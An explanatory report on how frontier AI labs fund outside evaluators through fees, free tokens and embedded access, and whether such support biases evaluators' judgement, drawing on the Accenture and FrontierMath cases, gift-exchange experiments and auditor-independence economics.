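# Lab funding of outside AI evaluators, and whether gifts bias their judgement

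## How outside AI evaluators are funded, and what counts as a gift

Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that develop the most capable AI models. Labs test their own models and also let outside organisations, called evaluators, test them or audit the labs' safety practices. Evaluators include nonprofits, consultancies and government bodies. Many receive something from the labs they judge, such as payment, free use of a model or desk space in their offices. AI governance researchers disagree about how much this support biases evaluators in the labs' favour, and the disagreement now matters in practice. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported for NPR that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators while questions remained about the field's independence.

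### What evaluators do, and who relies on them

Outside evaluators do much of their work before a model is released. The lab gives an evaluator early access to the model. The evaluator sets it tasks, such as finding flaws in software or finishing a long programming job alone, and reports what it was able to do. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, describes third-party assessment as a way to confirm a lab's own evaluations, or its claims about critical capabilities and safeguards.

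Evaluators also review risk reports, in which labs describe the dangers of their models and what they are doing about them. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, has reviewed several for Anthropic over the past year. METR's *Why donate?* lists a related project, the Frontier Risk Report, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk that developers will lose control of AI agents used inside the labs. METR also investigates incidents to work out why a model did something its developer did not want.

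In the newest arrangement, embedded evaluators work inside a lab with access close to an employee's. Anthropic explained in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that they can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about its release, talk to staff and check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic's embedded evaluators include the consultancy Accenture and METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, and kept the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

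Many people depend on the results of AI evaluations. The UK's AI Security Institute, itself an evaluator, describes its mission in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* as equipping governments with an empirical understanding of AI safety. Businesses look at evaluation scores when deciding which model to adopt, and investors look at them too. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) treats a model's capabilities as a credence good, the economists' term for something whose quality the buyer cannot judge directly. Car repair is the usual example, because most drivers cannot tell whether the old part needed replacing.

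Safety findings have the same property, to a greater degree. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it uses evaluators because it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, since some of the material would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It shows the material to evaluators, who publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. The public therefore relies most on evaluators' judgement where it cannot check that judgement, and bias there could go unnoticed for a long time.

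### Gifts, fees and room for judgement

A *gift* is something of value given with no agreed service in return, such as tomatoes a neighbour leaves on the doorstep. A *fee* is an agreed payment for a specified piece of work, such as what a home buyer pays a surveyor to inspect a house and write a report. *In-kind support* is goods or services provided instead of money, such as cakes a bakery sends to a school fair. It is a fee if the recipient agrees to do specified work in return, and otherwise a gift.

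*Positive reciprocity* means rewarding someone for a kindness even when doing so brings no further benefit, as when a traveller leaves a large tip for a helpful waiter in a town she will never visit again. *Discretion* is the range of judgements an evaluator could defend on the same evidence. For example, if a learner hesitates too long at a roundabout, a driving examiner could justify recording either a minor fault or a serious one.

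Gratitude and discretion matter most in combination. A driving examiner who feels grateful to a learner still can't pass him if he crashes, but she can mark a hesitation as minor. An AI evaluator has similar discretion when deciding whether a worrying result is an isolated glitch or a warning sign. A *tilt*, meaning a shift of judgement toward the interests of the lab that gave or paid, can therefore happen without anyone making a false statement.

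The most common form of lab support is free use of the lab's models, which can be hard to classify as a gift or a fee. Labs charge for use of their models by the token, a small chunk of text, and they often waive the charge for evaluators. METR states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies but makes use of "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering. When METR uses those tokens to test the lab's own model, the lab is supplying the object of the test, much as a carmaker hands over a car for a crash test. Free tokens for research and engineering outside such tests are a gift. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's head, has written that several labs provide ongoing free access for research even when METR is not conducting a specific evaluation, and she gave this as an example of METR's conflicting incentives.

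METR's account of its funding gives no dollar value for the tokens. MATS's *Financial Transparency* offers a sense of scale, though MATS trains AI safety researchers and is not an evaluator. MATS values its ChatGPT and Codex access from OpenAI at $120,000 (March 2026), an award from Google at $100,000 (November 2025) and credits from Anthropic at $35,000 (late 2024). Its cash donations in 2025 came to about $20.9 million, so Google's award that year equalled roughly half a percent of them. An evaluator that repeatedly runs AI agents for hours could easily use more than MATS does, and the value of its free access might be quite different as a share of its cash donations.

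### Where the money comes from

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) says that frontier companies currently choose and pay for their own evaluations. It calls this the "issuer-pays" model, after the credit-rating business, in which the company that issues a bond pays the agency that rates it. This is about right as a description of who initiates evaluations, but it oversimplifies who funds the evaluators, since several get most of their money from elsewhere.

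Epoch AI is a nonprofit research group that builds and runs tests of AI models. Its *Funders* page lists engagements with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, along with much philanthropic money. The group aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants do, so that it does not subsidise its partners, and it puts any profit into its mission, mainly its public research.

| Arrangement (December 2026) | Example | Gift, fee or mixed |
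|---|---|---|
| Direct fees | Anthropic pays Accenture for embedded evaluation | Fee |
| Free tokens | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have supplied METR | Mixed: test material when METR evaluates the lab's model, a gift when it does other research |
| Grants from labs | None among the donors that METR and Epoch AI name | Gift |
| Lab-paid benchmark building | OpenAI engaged Epoch AI to develop FrontierMath | Fee |
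| Philanthropy | Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $22.7 million in October 2026 | Gift, though not from a lab |
| Government money | The AI Security Institute supports METR, and the European AI Office has a contract with it | Mixed, and not from a lab |

The row for lab grants is surprising because it is hard to find a lab that gives unrestricted money to the organisation that audits it, which would be the clearest example of a gift. METR refuses lab money and also turns down donations from employees of frontier AI companies, a rule it ties to keeping its evaluations independent. For evaluators of this kind, the question about gifts therefore mostly concerns tokens, equipment and desks.

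Much of the funding comes from philanthropy instead, and a good deal of that comes from Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. It accounts for about $47.8 million of the donations that Epoch AI has listed since June 2022, and for roughly three-quarters of the cash donations that MATS received in 2025. An article in Tech Policy Press called such support unpredictable and insufficient, and proposed that labs pay into a common fund instead.

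### The mapping of 519 evaluations

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, provides the broadest evidence on who pays for evaluations. It covers 75 public system cards, the documents labs publish to describe a model's abilities, its risks and the tests behind those claims. The researchers traced every evaluation cited in the cards to the organisation that ran it, and then to that organisation's funders.

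Of the 519 evaluations mapped, 68% were internal, meaning that the lab had tested its own model. The other 166 or so came from outside, a little over two per card. Several labs used the same outside evaluators, and in some cases a lab had funded an evaluator that was helping to assess it.

A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources repeatedly funded the outside evaluators. Some repetition is inevitable in a field with few evaluators and few funders, so the researchers compared the pattern with what chance allocation would produce. The actual funding was significantly more concentrated.

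The study describes how funding is structured, but it does not examine whether evaluators with lab money reached more favourable conclusions than evaluators without it, which is the question of most interest. Concentrated funding need not come from labs, and a foundation that supports many evaluators may have no wish to please any lab. Counting evaluations also gives a quick benchmark run the same weight as a month of expert probing.

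The researchers acknowledged that they could see only what evaluators and funders disclose, so they may have missed several kinds of support. Epoch AI's list leaves out donations below $70,000 and may omit engagements below $30,000. Free tokens may never appear as funding, since METR can use a lot of them and still accurately report taking no money from AI companies. A contract can forbid an evaluator from naming its client. Money can also come indirectly from a lab, through a donor who holds shares in it. Most of these gaps would make the labs' role look smaller than it is, so the known cases of lab funding should be treated as a minimum. The concentration figure is harder to correct, because undisclosed small donors would lower it and undisclosed lab contracts could raise it.

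### Anthropic and Accenture

On September 18, 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture would place evaluators inside the company. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Its staff will attack Anthropic's models to find failures (red-teaming), look for signs that the models act against their developers' intentions (alignment assessment), and test the safeguards meant to block misuse. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already publicly committed to embedding outside evaluators.

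Anthropic wrote that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for AI model evaluation, which is a large sum for this field. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) reported that Accenture's shares rose 7% in extended trading. However, the investment is for building capacity rather than buying a particular report, and part of the money is Accenture's own.

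Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would fund its outside evaluator's work directly, though the lab said pooled or government money would be better. Neither of those funding sources exists yet, and there are no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they must report it.

Accenture buys Claude and helps sell it, as well as now being paid to evaluate it. It was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic had earlier announced a commercial agreement under which about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude and tens of thousands of the firm's developers would get Claude Code. The two companies also planned a joint offering to help clients adopt AI in their engineering departments, along with products for regulated industries such as finance and healthcare. A damaging finding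 about Claude's safety would be awkward for Accenture because it recommends Claude to banks and hospitals.

Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators should hold no equity in the lab and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture looks fairly independent financially. Its revenue is around $70 billion a year, and even if it received Anthropic's whole billion as fees, that would add about 0.3% a year. Operational independence is harder for Accenture to show, because its programmers use Claude Code every day. Nothing in the published terms is plainly a gift, because Anthropic is buying a service and the rest is ordinary commerce. Any pressure on Accenture comes from fees and from business the two firms hope to do together.

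### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The FrontierMath case is older and involved undisclosed funding. In November 2024 Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems used to score and compare models. It contained hundreds of original and very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI had built with more than 60 mathematicians. The leading models of the day solved fewer than 2% of them. Epoch AI did not mention in its paper that OpenAI had paid for the work.

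On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25%. Epoch AI revised the paper at the same time to acknowledge OpenAI's support. Some mathematicians who had written problems learned only then, or later, that OpenAI was the client. After a post on the forum LessWrong raised the issue in January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, replied that the contract had barred disclosure until around o3's launch, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Besiroglu added that OpenAI had access to much of the problem set and its solutions, except for a set held back for checking, and had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch AI later clarified that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them.

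This payment was also a fee. OpenAI paid for a specified product and received it. It also gained an advantage over rival labs, because it could see the questions and most of the answers. The case does not establish that Epoch AI favoured its client. In April 2025, Epoch AI published a result unfavourable to OpenAI, reporting that the publicly released o3 scored about 10% in its own test, well below OpenAI's figure. The gap does not prove wrongdoing by OpenAI, because the released model differed from the December version and the test conditions were also different.

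Yet marking answers right or wrong leaves an evaluator almost no discretion. Epoch AI had more room for judgement earlier, when it decided which problems to include, who could see the solutions and what to tell contributors. It accepted disclosure terms that suited OpenAI. Epoch AI now commits to disclosing research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. It has kept working for OpenAI, including on an audit of FrontierMath's data in 2026.

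### The question to be answered

Lab funding biases an evaluator's judgement when it changes how they interpret the same evidence. Suppose a model gets around a safeguard in two test runs out of 500. One evaluator calls this an isolated failure, another calls it an early warning, and both can defend their wording. If the first would have written "early warning" had the lab charged full price for its tokens, then the free tokens biased their judgement. Lab money can also distort evaluation without changing anyone's mind. A lab might hire only evaluators it expects to be gentle, or show them a flattering selection of the evidence, and both can happen even if the evaluators are impartial.

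The question is whether an evaluator, given the same evidence, would have judged differently without the lab's support. Nobody can observe the same evaluator judging the same model both with and without that support, and neither the mapping nor the two cases supplies that comparison. Most of the evidence on this question therefore has to come from experiments on gifts and from auditors in other industries.

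## The case that a gift biases its recipient even with no strings attached

People who distrust gifts to evaluators argue that a gift makes the recipient feel warmer toward the giver, and that this warmth affects the recipient's decisions. They say this can happen even if nobody asks for a favour and the recipient doesn't hope for a second gift and understands why the first was given. If they are right, a lab that waives an evaluator's token bill and sincerely wants nothing back has still made that evaluator a slightly worse judge of its models.

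### The duty to return a gift

The classic statement of this view is a 1924 essay by the anthropologist Marcel Mauss, who argued that people in archaic societies had a duty to give presents, accept them and repay them. Anyone who accepted a present took on a debt, even though the present looked voluntary. Mauss noticed that in ancient German the word *gift* meant both a present and poison. Akerlof (1982), in *Labor Contracts as Partial Gift Exchange*, traced the double meaning to the harm that threatened a recipient who failed to repay.

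The sociologist Gouldner extended the idea to modern life in *The Norm of Reciprocity* (1960), proposing that moral codes everywhere require people to help those who have helped them and not to injure them. The second requirement is more awkward for evaluators, who rarely have occasion to do a lab a favour but hurt the company that supplied their tokens every time they publish a damaging finding.

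Gouldner also distinguished reciprocity as a pattern of exchange from reciprocity as a moral norm, a distinction Komter (2014) takes up in *Idealized versus Real-Life Reciprocity*. Two neighbours may lend each other tools for years because each expects to need to borrow again. Self-interest is enough to explain that exchange, so it isn't evidence of positive reciprocity.

Mauss's own examples make it hard to tell whether people repay gifts out of obligation or self-interest. One example was the potlatch, a periodic feast among peoples of the Pacific Northwest. According to *The Economy of Regard* (1997), he analysed it as a status competition in generosity and waste, which gives the host a selfish reason to be generous. Showing that a gift binds with no strings attached requires a case in which the recipient repays it despite gaining nothing by doing so.

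### The clerks who worked too fast

The economist George Akerlof thought he had found such a case in an office that the sociologist George Homans had observed for six months. Ten young women there recorded customers' payments on ledger cards for a utility company in New England. The company expected 300 cards an hour and mildly rebuked anyone who fell short. The women averaged 353, and the two fastest managed 438 and 439. All ten earned the same wage. Promotion usually meant more responsibility for the same money, and two of them turned it down.

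Standard economics can't easily explain what these clerks and their employer did. If the clerks disliked effort, they should have slowed down to 300. If some of them enjoyed working fast, the company could have raised the standard for those women without losing them, but it didn't. Akerlof concluded that the two sides were exchanging gifts. The clerks gave effort beyond the minimum. The company paid more than they could earn elsewhere and put no pressure on the two slowest, who barely cleared 300. Economists call this *gift exchange*, in which one side gives more than it must and the other responds with more than it must.

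Akerlof thought that employees develop feelings for the institutions they deal with and half treat them as persons ("the friendly bank"). This answers the objection that people feel grateful to friends but not to corporations such as AI labs. The gifts he described were also only partial, because they came with an ordinary contract that set a wage and a minimum standard. An evaluator working for a fee could therefore still receive something extra that felt like a kindness.

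Ten clerks in one office are weak evidence, though. They may have liked the rhythm of fast work, or worked hard for each other's sake, which Akerlof considered part of the explanation.

### A market where sellers could repay a good price

An experiment can remove most of these other motives. Fehr, Kirchsteiger and Riedl (1993), in *Does Fairness Prevent Market Clearing*, set up a small market in which buyers called out prices, and a seller who accepted a price then chose the quality of the good. The buyer stands for an employer offering a wage, and the seller for a worker who takes the job and then decides how hard to work.

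Suppose a buyer has agreed to pay 50 tokens, and good quality costs the seller 10 tokens to supply while poor quality costs nothing. The seller keeps 40 tokens by supplying good quality and 50 by supplying poor quality. Because the price is already settled, a seller who cares only about money will supply the worst quality the rules allow. A self-interested buyer can foresee this and should offer the lowest price that some seller will accept, since paying more won't improve the quality.

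Buyers instead offered prices substantially above the market-clearing level, the price at which supply meets demand. They expected good quality in return, and on average the sellers supplied it. *Gift exchange and reciprocity in competitive experimental markets* (Fehr, Kirchsteiger and Riedl, 1998) suggested that economists had missed this behaviour because three decades of experimental markets, which had settled at the competitive price, gave participants no way to repay a gift.

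The buyers gave partly out of self-interest, and sellers still returned their generosity. But there is another possible explanation. A seller who had just received a high price was better off than she expected, and may simply have been sharing her good luck with a buyer who was now worse off. The market also had nobody in the public's position. Sellers paid for their own generosity, whereas an evaluator who goes easy on a lab does so at the public's expense.

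### The decision maker, the client and the two producers

Ulrike Malmendier and Klaus Schmidt designed an experiment that included that missing person. They reported a first version, with 356 students in Munich, in *You Owe Me* (2012). The journal version, *You Owe Me* (2017), had a larger sample, 740 undergraduates according to the American Economic Association's summary, *You owe me* (2017).

In each round, two producers each offered a product, and a decision maker had to buy one of them for a client. The products were lotteries that paid the client one of two amounts with equal probability. In one round, the first product paid 17 or 19 tokens and the second paid 10 or 14. The producer whose product the decision maker chose earned 16 tokens, and the other earned nothing. The decision maker earned a fixed 20 tokens whatever she chose, and was instructed to decide in the client's best interest.

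At the start of each round, the experimenters gave one producer an extra token. The producer could keep it or give it to the decision maker, who could not refuse it. If the producer gave it away, the decision maker received two tokens, a tenth of her wage.

The rest of the design removed every ordinary reason to return the favour:

- Players were anonymous and met new partners in each of the 20 rounds, so the decision maker could not earn further gifts by being helpful.
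- Producers decided on the gift before they saw the products, so it carried no information about quality.
- Neither the producers nor the client learned which product she had chosen. They saw only their total earnings at the end.

Malmendier and Schmidt also ran a baseline condition without gifts. In 92% of cases, decision makers chose what their clients wanted, and when a product was worse on average, they bought it less than 10% of the time.

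### What the gift did

Gifts had a large effect in the 2012 version. Decision makers chose the giver's product 68% of the time, against 34% for the same products in the baseline. Part of that increase came from rounds in which the two products had equal average value, so the client lost little. More troubling, decision makers still chose the giver's product 49% of the time when it paid the client six tokens less on average and was worse by any reasonable standard, whatever the client's attitude to risk.

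Producers who kept the token lost sales. When a producer had the better product, by two tokens on average, but gave no gift, decision makers bought it only 56% of the time, compared with 92% for the same products in the baseline. The client lost out here too, because the decision maker was using the client's money to punish the producer.

These percentages are based on only some of the 356 students, since most played producers or clients or took part in other conditions. The 480 choices in the main gift condition came from 24 decision makers. The larger published sample, with 72 decision makers across the gift and baseline conditions, produced somewhat smaller but still large effects. In the published paper's appendix, Malmendier and Schmidt estimated that a gift raised the giver's chances by 29 percentage points overall and by 27 points when the product was six tokens worse. Withholding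 the gift lowered the producer's chances by 15 points.

Decision makers knew that the gifts were influencing them. At the end of the experiment, when they were paid for accurate guesses, they estimated that they had chosen the client's preferred product 64% of the time. The true figure was 63.9%. They guessed that other decision makers had done so only 58% of the time. Almost all of them strongly agreed that producers gave gifts to influence them, and the producers admitted this.

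On the same questionnaire, two-thirds of decision makers strongly agreed that they liked a giver better than the other producer, and about half strongly agreed that the giver deserved the sale. Only a fifth strongly agreed that they had felt obliged to buy. Despite the study's title, most of these students described something closer to goodwill than to Mauss's debt. A rule requiring evaluators to check whether they feel obliged could miss this goodwill.

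### Why theories of generosity do not predict this

Malmendier and Schmidt chose the payoffs so that most existing economic theories of generosity would predict no favouritism.

One family of theories holds that people care how money ends up shared. An altruist wants the total to be as large as possible. Whichever product she buys, one producer gets 16 tokens and the other gets nothing, so her choice affects the total only through the client's income, and she should buy what is best for the client. Someone who dislikes inequality should do the same, because she is already at least as well off as everyone else and the client is the one person she can raise toward her own level. So should someone who wants to help whoever has least. This also rules out the explanation that left the earlier market experiment in doubt, that the decision maker merely wants to share her good luck, because she would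 have no reason to share it with the giver in particular.

Another theory, that people reward those who show themselves to be kind, fits poorly because selfish producers also had good reason to give. Giving cost a producer one token and a sale was worth 16, so even a selfish producer should have given if it raised the chance of a sale by more than 6.25 percentage points. In the 2012 data, the difference between giving and withholding was 47 points, so a gift was not a sign of kindness.

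The theory that people repay kind *intentions* is harder to dismiss. In its technical version, an act counts as kind if it leaves the other person better off than the alternative would, which a gift always does. Malmendier and Schmidt proved that the theory allows an outcome in which the producer gives and the decision maker rewards him, so the choices alone do not refute it. Their case against it depends on the questionnaire, in which decision makers mostly denied that producers were trying to be nice. Answers given after the event are weaker evidence than choices made for money, so the theory may be more plausible than Malmendier and Schmidt allow.

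### A model in which a gift changes whose interests count

Malmendier and Schmidt's own explanation is that a gift creates a bond. In their model, each person cares about her own income and also, to some degree, about everyone else's:

*U = m + α₁m₁ + α₂m₂ + α₃m₃*

Here *m* is the decision maker's own income, *m₁* to *m₃* are the incomes of the giver, the rival producer and the client, and each *α* is the weight she puts on the corresponding person. All three weights start at the same value *α*, between 0 and 1. A gift multiplies the giver's weight by a factor *k*, which is larger than 1 and differs from person to person.

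Suppose the giver's product is worse for the client by *Δ* tokens. Buying it gives the giver 16 tokens, which the decision maker now values at 16*kα*. Buying the rival's product gives the rival 16 tokens and the client an extra *Δ*, which she values at 16*α* + *αΔ*. She favours the giver when the first amount is larger, which simplifies to:

*k > 1 + Δ/16*

For her to choose the giver's product when it is six tokens worse, *k* must exceed 1.375, which means she has to care about the giver about 38% more than she cares about a stranger. Modest favouritism is therefore enough to sell a plainly inferior product.

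The formula also implies that the gift should stop working if the harm to the client grows. At a difference of 16 tokens, *k* would have to exceed 2 for the gift to work. The published study added rounds with a difference that large, and its estimates imply that decision makers in those rounds rarely bought the giver's product, even after a gift.

The model also makes sense of the results from a condition with no client, in which the decision maker bought the product for herself. Her own income counts in full while the giver's counts only at weight *kα*, so she chooses the giver's product only if *k > 1 + Δ/(16α)*. If *α* is a quarter, a product six tokens worse requires a *k* above 2.5. Decision makers in this condition still favoured givers when the products were close, but not when the giver's product was six tokens worse, so they were less willing to repay a gift with their own money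 than with a client's.

The decision maker gives less weight to a producer who keeps the token instead of giving it than to a stranger. If that producer's product is two tokens better for the client, the decision maker rejects it once the weight falls by more than an eighth.

Malmendier and Schmidt built the model to fit behaviour they had already observed, and *k* can take whatever values the data require, so its agreement with the main results is a weak test of it. The model is more informative about what counts as a gift. In the model, the weight on a producer depends on how much better he behaves than the decision maker *expected*, so a gift that everyone takes for granted should have little effect.

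### Larger gifts, disclosure and a share of the profit

Rules on gifts usually limit their size or require disclosure. The experiment tested both, along with a way for the client to compete for the decision maker's loyalty. The table gives Malmendier and Schmidt's published estimates, in percentage points relative to the baseline without gifts.

| Condition | Effect of a gift on the giver's chances, all rounds | Effect when the giver's product was six tokens worse |
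|---|---|---|
| Small gift | +29 | +27 |
| Small gift, no client | +19 | −6 |
| Small gift, with disclosure | +22 | +7 |
| Small gift, with disclosure and punishment | +21 | +16 |
| Gift three times as large | +16 | +11 |
| Small gift, client shares profit | +25 | +2 |
| Small gift, client could share profit but does not | +39 | +56 |

Tripling the gift made it less effective. In Malmendier and Schmidt's model, a gift has less effect when the recipient expects it. In the 2012 data, producers passed the large gift on to decision makers 92% of the time and the small one about 71% of the time, so the large gift was less of a pleasant surprise. Malmendier and Schmidt also offered a simpler explanation, that a large gift makes the attempt at influence too obvious and some people resist it. The results fit both explanations. It would be rash to conclude that a lab can make its support harmless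 by increasing it, because the evidence for the difference is weak (p = 0.10) and the large gift still influenced choices.

Under disclosure, the client saw whether the producer had given a gift and which product the decision maker bought, and the decision maker knew this. Across all rounds the gift's effect barely changed, and the authors concluded that disclosure on its own does not work. But when the giver's product was clearly worse (last column of the table), the effect fell from 27 points to 7, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.056). In the 2012 data, the share choosing the clearly worse product also fell, from about half to a quarter. Perhaps people are willing to be seen favouring the giver when the choice is debatable, but not when it is indefensible. The evidence for this is only suggestive, particularly since the condition that added punishment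 showed a smaller drop.

In the profit-sharing condition, the client could promise the decision maker a tenth of the proceeds, but fewer than a third of clients did. The gift's effect on clearly worse products vanished when the client made this promise and roughly doubled when the client declined to, as if the decision maker also resented the client. A fixed wage seems to have secured her loyalty only when nobody had mentioned the possibility of more.

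### From students to evaluators

The roles in AI evaluation match those in the study closely enough to make the result worrying. The lab is the producer that gives the gift, which here is free use of its models. The evaluator is the decision maker, and its main income, like the decision maker's wage, often does not depend on what it finds. The public is the client, since it relies on a judgement it cannot check. The rival producer is another lab, at least when an evaluator compares labs.

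Often an evaluator makes no such comparison. Someone reviewing a single lab's risk report has to decide how serious a finding is, and if she is too lenient, all the harm falls on the public. The authors did not model this case, but their approach extends to it. Suppose mild wording benefits the lab by *G* and harms the public by *L*. An evaluator who weighs both equally uses mild wording only if *G* is larger than *L*. After a gift, she uses it if *kG* is larger than *L*. The gift therefore changes her decision only when the public's loss is moderately larger than the lab's gain, by up to 40% if *k* is 1.4. Many arguments about whether to call a failure "isolated" could fall in that range. A finding that a model could help someone kill thousands of people would fall far outside it. Nobody has measured *k* for a professional evaluator, so this reasoning indicates which decisions a gift might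 bias, but not how large the bias is.

The stakes in the experiment were tiny. Students earned about €12.50 for an hour, including €4 for turning up, which works out at roughly 40 cents a round. The gift and the harm to the client were each worth a few cents. It is disturbing that so small a gift could change so many decisions, but the students may have favoured the giver partly because nobody stood to lose much. An evaluator presumably knows that softening a report on a dangerous model is far worse than costing a client a few cents.

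The students also had no professional duty beyond one line of instructions. They had no training, no reputation to protect and no colleagues who would read their reasoning. A student only had to click on a product, whereas an evaluator has to explain in writing why a result is or isn't alarming, and other specialists can criticise that explanation. Even as a professional, Schmidt asks his students not to send him presents because he fears they might affect how he assesses their work, AEA reports. But that is one person's opinion of himself, and the experiment didn't test anyone like him, or any organisations. The tokens went straight to the person who made the decision, while a lab's free credits go to an institution whose report writers may never think about who paid for them.

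Another difference is that the students met each producer once, whereas evaluators deal with the same few labs for years. The one-off design shows that goodwill alone can produce favouritism, but it leaves out any wish to keep receiving gifts, which would add to the pressure on a real evaluator. Goodwill itself might fade with repetition. If labs routinely give evaluators free access, evaluators will come to expect it, and on Malmendier and Schmidt's model an expected gift earns little gratitude, while withdrawing it would provoke a reaction.

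Finally, the experiment let only one producer in each round give, because two competing gifts might cancel out. METR has had free tokens from five companies, so any favouritism among those five may well cancel out, but leniency toward all of them at the public's expense would not. A sixth lab that charged METR the full price would be in the position of a producer who could have given a gift but didn't. If evaluators behaved like the students, METR would judge that lab more harshly than its models deserved.

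## The case that fees from the audited party are the stronger pressure

In Malmendier and Schmidt's experiment, the decision maker could gain nothing by pleasing the giver. Auditors usually want their clients to hire them again, and many researchers who study auditors think this prospect of future income is the main source of bias, stronger than gratitude for what the auditor has already received. If so, a lab's gift would have little effect on an evaluator that expected nothing further, while an ordinary fee would have a large effect on one that needed the next contract.

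The evidence comes from studies of financial auditors, pollution auditors and credit-rating agencies. Much of it concerns professionals doing their real jobs, an advantage over the experiments on gifts. But none of the studies compared a fee with a gift of the same value, so the claim that fees are *stronger* depends on comparing results from very different settings.

### What a client is worth to its auditor

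Linda DeAngelo set out the best-known version of the argument in 1981. As Simunic and Stein (1986) explain in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, she assumed that a company's first audit costs the auditor more than later ones, because the auditor has to learn how the business works. Auditors competing for a new client therefore bid below cost for the first year, a practice called low-balling, and expect to earn the money back on later audits.

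Suppose the first audit of a client costs an auditor $150,000 and each later one costs $100,000. The auditor might charge $110,000 in the first year, losing $40,000, and $120,000 a year after that. The client may well stay, since changing auditors is inconvenient, and each later year then brings the auditor a surplus of $20,000. That surplus is a *quasi-rent*, the profit an auditor expects from keeping a client, beyond what it could earn elsewhere.

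The client can take away the auditor's expected future profit (its quasi-rent) by leaving, which gives it power over the auditor. Only future income has this effect, because an auditor who cared only about money would have no reason to favor a client in return for fees already received. By the same logic, free tokens put pressure on an evaluator that expects to need more next year, whether or not anyone calls them a gift.

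An auditor that slants a report to keep one client risks losing its others if somebody finds out. DeAngelo described the quasi-rents from all an auditor's clients as a "collateral bond", which works like the deposit a tenant loses for damaging a flat. Large firms have more to lose, so she predicted that they would be more independent. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, likewise treated the spread of an auditor's income across clients as the key private incentive for good work.

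Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown auditors' costs fall much with practice. But an auditor could value an existing client for other reasons. *A multiperiod model and experimental evidence of independence and lowballing*, for example, derives low-balling from the assumption that an auditor and its current client know more than outsiders about the cost and quality of future audits. An AI evaluator that has spent months adapting its test software to one lab's systems would also lose something if the lab switched to another evaluator.

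DeAngelo defined audit quality as the probability that an auditor will both discover a problem and report it. Simunic and Stein also objected that her link between the bond and *discovery* was vague, and this objection is harder to answer. Fear of exposure gives an auditor a reason to report what it has found, but much less reason to look hard in the first place. An AI evaluator that stops testing early, for example, may have found no problems to conceal.

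### An evaluator with four labs as clients

A hypothetical evaluator has four lab clients, each worth $1 million to it in future profit. The sums are invented, though Epoch AI does list engagements with four labs. One client, Lab A, has a model that got around a safeguard in a few test runs. Lab A hints that it will hire someone else next time if the evaluator calls this an early warning in its report. The evaluator could call it an isolated failure instead.

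If the evaluator refuses to be lenient, it loses Lab A and $1 million. If it gives in and someone exposes the leniency, the other three labs leave and it loses $3 million. With a 10% chance of exposure, giving in costs $300,000 on average, so an evaluator that cared only about money would give in. Refusing loses less money on average only if the chance of exposure is above one in three.

More generally, giving in pays when:

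*sA > pR*

Here *A* is the value of the client applying the pressure, *s* is the chance that an honest report will drive it away, *R* is the value of everything the evaluator would lose if exposed, and *p* is the chance of exposure. If all the clients are worth the same and Lab A is certain to leave (*s* = 1), only the number of clients matters:

| Number of equal clients | Giving in pays if the chance of exposure is below |
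|---|---|
| 1 | Any level |
| 2 | 100% |
| 4 | 33% |
| 11 | 10% |
| 21 | 5% |

The chance of exposure is probably low for AI evaluators. False company accounts often come to light when the company runs out of cash, but there may be no similar event to expose a softened safety finding. The lab can keep the underlying evidence confidential, and if it does come out, the evaluator can defend "isolated failure" as a reasonable interpretation. If the chance of exposure is 5%, an evaluator would need more than 20 other clients of equal value for honesty to be more profitable, and there may not be that many frontier labs.

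Honesty would be easier in this example if Lab A's threat were weak. If an honest report had only a 10% chance of driving the lab away, honesty would cost the evaluator $100,000 on average, while giving in at a 5% chance of exposure would cost $150,000. Honesty would also be easier if the evaluator had funders who would withdraw if it lost its independence. A $10 million foundation grant would raise *R* from $3 million to $13 million and lower the break-even chance of exposure from 33% to about 8%. Philanthropic money can therefore protect even an evaluator that takes fees from labs.

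It is harder for an evaluator to stay honest when one client pays much more than the others. If Lab A were worth $5 million and the other three still $1 million each, the evaluator would make more money by giving in to Lab A, even if exposure were certain.

Accenture is a puzzling case for this model. DeAngelo's argument suggests that it should be among the most independent evaluators, because its revenue from other clients gives it a far larger bond than any small nonprofit's. But a bank that hires Accenture to run its payroll may not care whether the firm was lenient about an AI model, and revenue that an evaluator would keep even if its leniency were exposed gives it no incentive to be honest. Accenture also stands to lose more than its evaluation fees if it falls out with Anthropic, because it helps to sell Claude.

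All these calculations assume that the other labs dislike a lenient evaluator. They might, since an endorsement from an evaluator known to be lenient is worth little. But if they mainly want an easy report, exposing an evaluator as lenient would attract them to it, and the bond would reward the leniency it was meant to prevent.

### Bias without a decision to cheat

DeAngelo describes an auditor who weighs the gains from a false report and decides whether to issue one. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that such deliberate calculation is rare. They propose "moral seduction" instead, in which pressures on professionals build up gradually and most of those affected sincerely believe their slanted conclusions are fair.

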